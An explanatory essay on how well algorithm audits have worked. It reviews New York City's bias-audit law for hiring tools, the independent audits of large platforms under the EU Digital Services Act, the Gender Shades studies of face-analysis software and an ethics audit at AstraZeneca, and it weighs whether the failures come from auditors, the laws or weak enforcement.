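New York City and the European Union have required audits of algorithms for several years, and outside researchers were testing commercial face-analysis programs before either law took effect. These audits provide some evidence of whether auditing changes what companies do, but the evidence is uneven, mainly because few people measured how the systems behaved beforehand.

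### New York's hiring law

In November 2021, the New York City Council passed a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), also requires employers to publish a summary of the latest audit results before they use a tool, and to tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

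The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The city's rules include a worked example, from which these rows come:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
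|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the same example, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.979, so an auditor who compared only the sexes would see almost no difference. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Native American women fall just below that line, but if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Results for such small groups are unstable, so the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but many audits therefore include no results for indigenous applicants.

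When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

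Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Legislators relied on publicity instead, reasoning that applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and that employers would then press their suppliers for fairer ones.

### Why a missing report did not prove a violation

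For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

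These numbers suggest widespread noncompliance, but the researchers could not show that any employer without a report had broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

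Suppose the clothes retailer opens a shop in New York and buys a program that scores applicants' CVs. The retailer does not need an audit if the score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview for 60%. It does need one for the same program if the score still counts for 40% but the interview and references count for 30% each. Applicants cannot see these weights.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report somewhere the students did not look, or received a bad result and hidden it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

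Some signs suggest that employers hid bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining may be rational, because the fines for using a tool unlawfully every day for a year total at most about $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more and the published report would help the people suing. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue.

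One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools to screen CVs for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Nobody audits the people who now read those CVs, so it is unknown whether the change helped applicants.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

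This is more consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 than it seems, because the earlier sample averaged about 30 ratios per report. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and scattered at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

The larger problem is that the ratios establish little, because the sex or race of some applicants was missing in 83% of the audits. In the city's own worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but it also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% and their impact ratio to 0.51. That extreme is very unlikely. Under the same kind of assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure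 fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some cases, they generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The groups' results are then usually nearly equal, regardless of how the hiring tool treats real people.

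Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from many of a supplier's customers, so readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate.

Nobody can use these reports to measure whether discrimination has fallen since 2023. Only 13 of the 25 reports from that year were followed by a new one in 2024, and some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

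### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told council members that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. The department had received few complaints, but this is poor evidence of compliance because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool has scored them.

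The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department's officials did not use the workbook they had for these checks or consult the city's technology office, though they could have. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

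The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. These changes may soon show how much of the law's poor record was due to the department's earlier passivity.

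### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to a much smaller group of much larger companies. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The audits cover many duties, including several related to the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The European Commission publishes the list of companies covered, so a platform cannot avoid an audit by deciding that the law does not apply to it.

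*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the platform chooses and pays the auditor, who must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the platform complies. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the rule that any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommended measures and a timetable. Platforms then report on what they did about the recommendations, as Google does for YouTube, its search engine and three other services.

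*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the Commission's draft rules for these audits, under which auditors would consider three risks: that the platform breaks a rule, that its own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. Accountants traditionally multiply such risks. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a platform shows targeted advertisements to children, a 50% chance that its controls miss this, and a 25% chance that the auditor does too. The risk of an undetected breach is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%. But an auditor who relies on the same records as the platform's controls may miss every breach that those controls miss, which would raise the risk to 20%.

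*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round of audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both accounting firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial auditing. Auditors using it inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. The two firms still checked similar duties in very different ways.

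| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let users change how the platform chooses recommendations** | Auditors compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Auditors checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Auditors could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the year |
| **Protect minors, including from advertising based on profiling** | Auditors reported that the platform sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Auditors accepted the age that users state | Auditors disclaimed an opinion on the general duty to protect minors because the Commission was investigating |
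| **Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health** | Auditors checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Auditors noted that contracts assign responsibility for the data | Auditors tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted that they could not verify something. The other platforms' auditors gave positive conclusions, although they faced similar difficulties and published little evidence of having overcome them. If this pattern is general, a platform benefits from an auditor who does not disclose doubts. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, so confidential annexes may contain some of the missing tests.

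The disagreements arise partly from the law's wording. It bans profiling-based advertising when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, but does not say how certain the platform must be. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some platforms defined their own benchmarks for compliance. The Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how the auditors of eight platforms handled the duty to let influencers label paid content, and also reports significant variation. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that rigid standards might not suit such different platforms. Still, whether a child who claims to be 19 counts as a minor should not depend on which platform the child uses or which firm audits it.

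### What followed the platform audits

Audit opinions under the Digital Services Act have mostly been unfavourable. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024 every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, while Stripchat received a positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments.

KPMG (2026) reports more encouraging results. Between the two rounds, positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages appear to count opinions on individual duties. Each platform has dozens of duties, so nearly every platform can fail at least one even if auditors are satisfied with most of what they check.

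The improvement may mean that platforms corrected faults the auditors had found. It could also mean that auditors became more lenient, that they interpreted the duties differently, or that platforms replaced strict auditors. KPMG, which sells these audits, has an interest in the first explanation.

At least one platform replaced a strict auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X then hired BDO instead of working on FTI's recommendations. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but it had opened the investigation behind the fine two years earlier, before FTI's audit.

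FTI was unusual in being willing to judge matters under investigation. When auditors decline to judge such matters, as KPMG did with TikTok's protection of minors, their reports contain the least information about the subjects that most concern regulators.

There is more evidence that audits have informed officials than that they have changed platforms. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the European Commission and national regulators used the first audits, together with the platforms' own risk assessments, to identify the most common risks. The civil-liberties group Liberties compared the first two sets of risk assessments and found no meaningful development in how companies describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

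### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Some of the best evidence that an outside audit can change an AI product is several years old. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing collections contained too few dark-skinned faces. They used the photographs to test gender-classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 21% to 35%.

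Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, original audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

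All three audited companies had released new versions of their systems, which improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, had high error rates. This suggests that being publicly named contributed to the improvements, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The researchers did not choose the audited companies at random, and they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving too. The audited companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, and their systems may have improved more on those than on other faces.

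Amazon rejected the result, arguing that the researchers had tested its face-analysis feature rather than the face recognition that police used. In 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling face recognition to the police. By then many people objected to police use of the technology however accurate it was, and measuring error rates could not resolve that objection.

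### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Buolamwini and Gebru needed no cooperation from the companies they tested. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi did have a company's cooperation for *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-based Auditing* (2022). They spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its use of AI. The audit's criteria were ethical principles that AstraZeneca had adopted itself.

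The main difficulties in AstraZeneca's AI audit were those of running any large organisation, whereas most earlier writing on AI audits had focused on metrics and technical tools. Managers had to agree on common standards for departments that were used to making their own decisions, decide which systems the audit should cover, and persuade staff to change how they worked. The Dutch government's auditors found similar management problems when they examined nine algorithms used by public bodies.

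AstraZeneca also struggled to measure what the audit achieved. The study is good evidence about what an ethics audit requires of a company, but not about whether AstraZeneca's systems treated anyone better afterwards. AstraZeneca volunteered for the audit and funded Mökander's doctoral studies, so the case reveals little about how a reluctant company would behave.

### Comfort without knowledge

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the best-known general criticism of auditing, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often become "rituals of verification". An organisation creates records for auditors to inspect, and the inspection reassures the public whether or not anyone has learned how well the organisation does its work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits.

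New York's audits with random scores fit this description of a ritual meant to reassure almost perfectly. The auditors completed every calculation, but nobody learned how the tools treated applicants. The European audits fit it less well, since they produced negative opinions on nearly every platform. *Gender Shades* caused alarm rather than reassuring people, probably in part because the companies had not hired the auditors.

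Another criticism is that weak audits give companies credibility they have not earned. Gerchick and colleagues quote a supplier that presented its audit as ensuring that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Some journalists also reported that the law required companies to prove their software was free from bias.

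The evidence shows that companies exaggerated what their audits established, but not how many people believed the claims or how much harm they did. Trained students struggled to find the audit reports, so the reports are unlikely to have reassured many applicants. Employers choosing a hiring tool are a more likely audience, but none of these studies measured whether audits influenced their choices.

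### Checking what is easy to document

Critics also complain that auditors, including those who carried out the European audits, examine whatever is easiest to document. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a platform offers an option to change its recommendations, but measuring how much the option changes them takes repeated tests on many accounts. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. For 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok told them that they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that the explanations existed would have missed this error. The researchers therefore want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them.

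The text of Local Law 144 has the same weakness. It requires impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, which many American employers already record, but not for age or disability.

*Gender Shades* shows that auditors can create new measurements when the existing ones are inadequate. Buolamwini and Gebru could not have properly measured errors for darker-skinned women with the available photographs, so they made a better collection. This approach still gives auditors something definite to measure, which defenders of existing audits can argue is necessary to avoid arbitrary verdicts. However, it takes time and money, and a firm that charges a fixed fee for a routine audit has little reason to do it.

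A broader defence of the law is that critics could find these faults only because it made companies publish the audits. Wright and colleagues, who criticise Local Law 144, think it may still do some good by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. Defenders can also point to the Gujarat experiment, in which better terms for auditors led to more truthful reports and less pollution. That result is a good reason not to give up on auditing, but it does not excuse New York or the EU for letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

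### Bad audits, bad laws and weak enforcement

One way to find the cause of a failure is to ask whether a more careful auditor could have prevented it under the same law.

| Failure | Could a better auditor have prevented it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decided for themselves whether they needed an audit | No | Legal design |
| Employers could lawfully keep tools with very low impact ratios | No | Legal design |
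| New York officials found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17 | No | Enforcement |
| Auditors "passed" tools despite missing most of the demographic data | Yes | Auditing |
| Auditors calculated ratios from random scores | Yes, by refusing to do so | Auditing, under a rule that barely limited test data |
| Auditors reported that YouTube could identify minors but published no figures | Yes | Auditing |
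| Auditors accepted users' stated age as reasonable certainty | Partly | Vague law and undemanding auditing |
| X replaced its critical auditor | No | Legal design |

It is not always clear whether a bad audit is the fault of the auditor or the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Careful auditors could use that freedom well, but it also allowed others to comply while doing very little.

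Most of New York's failures came from the law and its enforcement, so better auditors would not have fixed them. The European law avoids the worst of these problems because officials know which companies it covers and receive every report. Compared with New York's, more of its remaining problems come from the auditors' methods and the platforms' freedom to change auditors.

Wright and colleagues propose that New York's law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer claims to give it. The retailer could then no longer avoid an audit by keeping the CV score's weight at 40% and cutting the number of criteria from three to two. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to send each report to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one archive and keep the old versions. With both changes, if an inspector knew that the retailer used the program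 and found no report in the archive, that would prove a violation.
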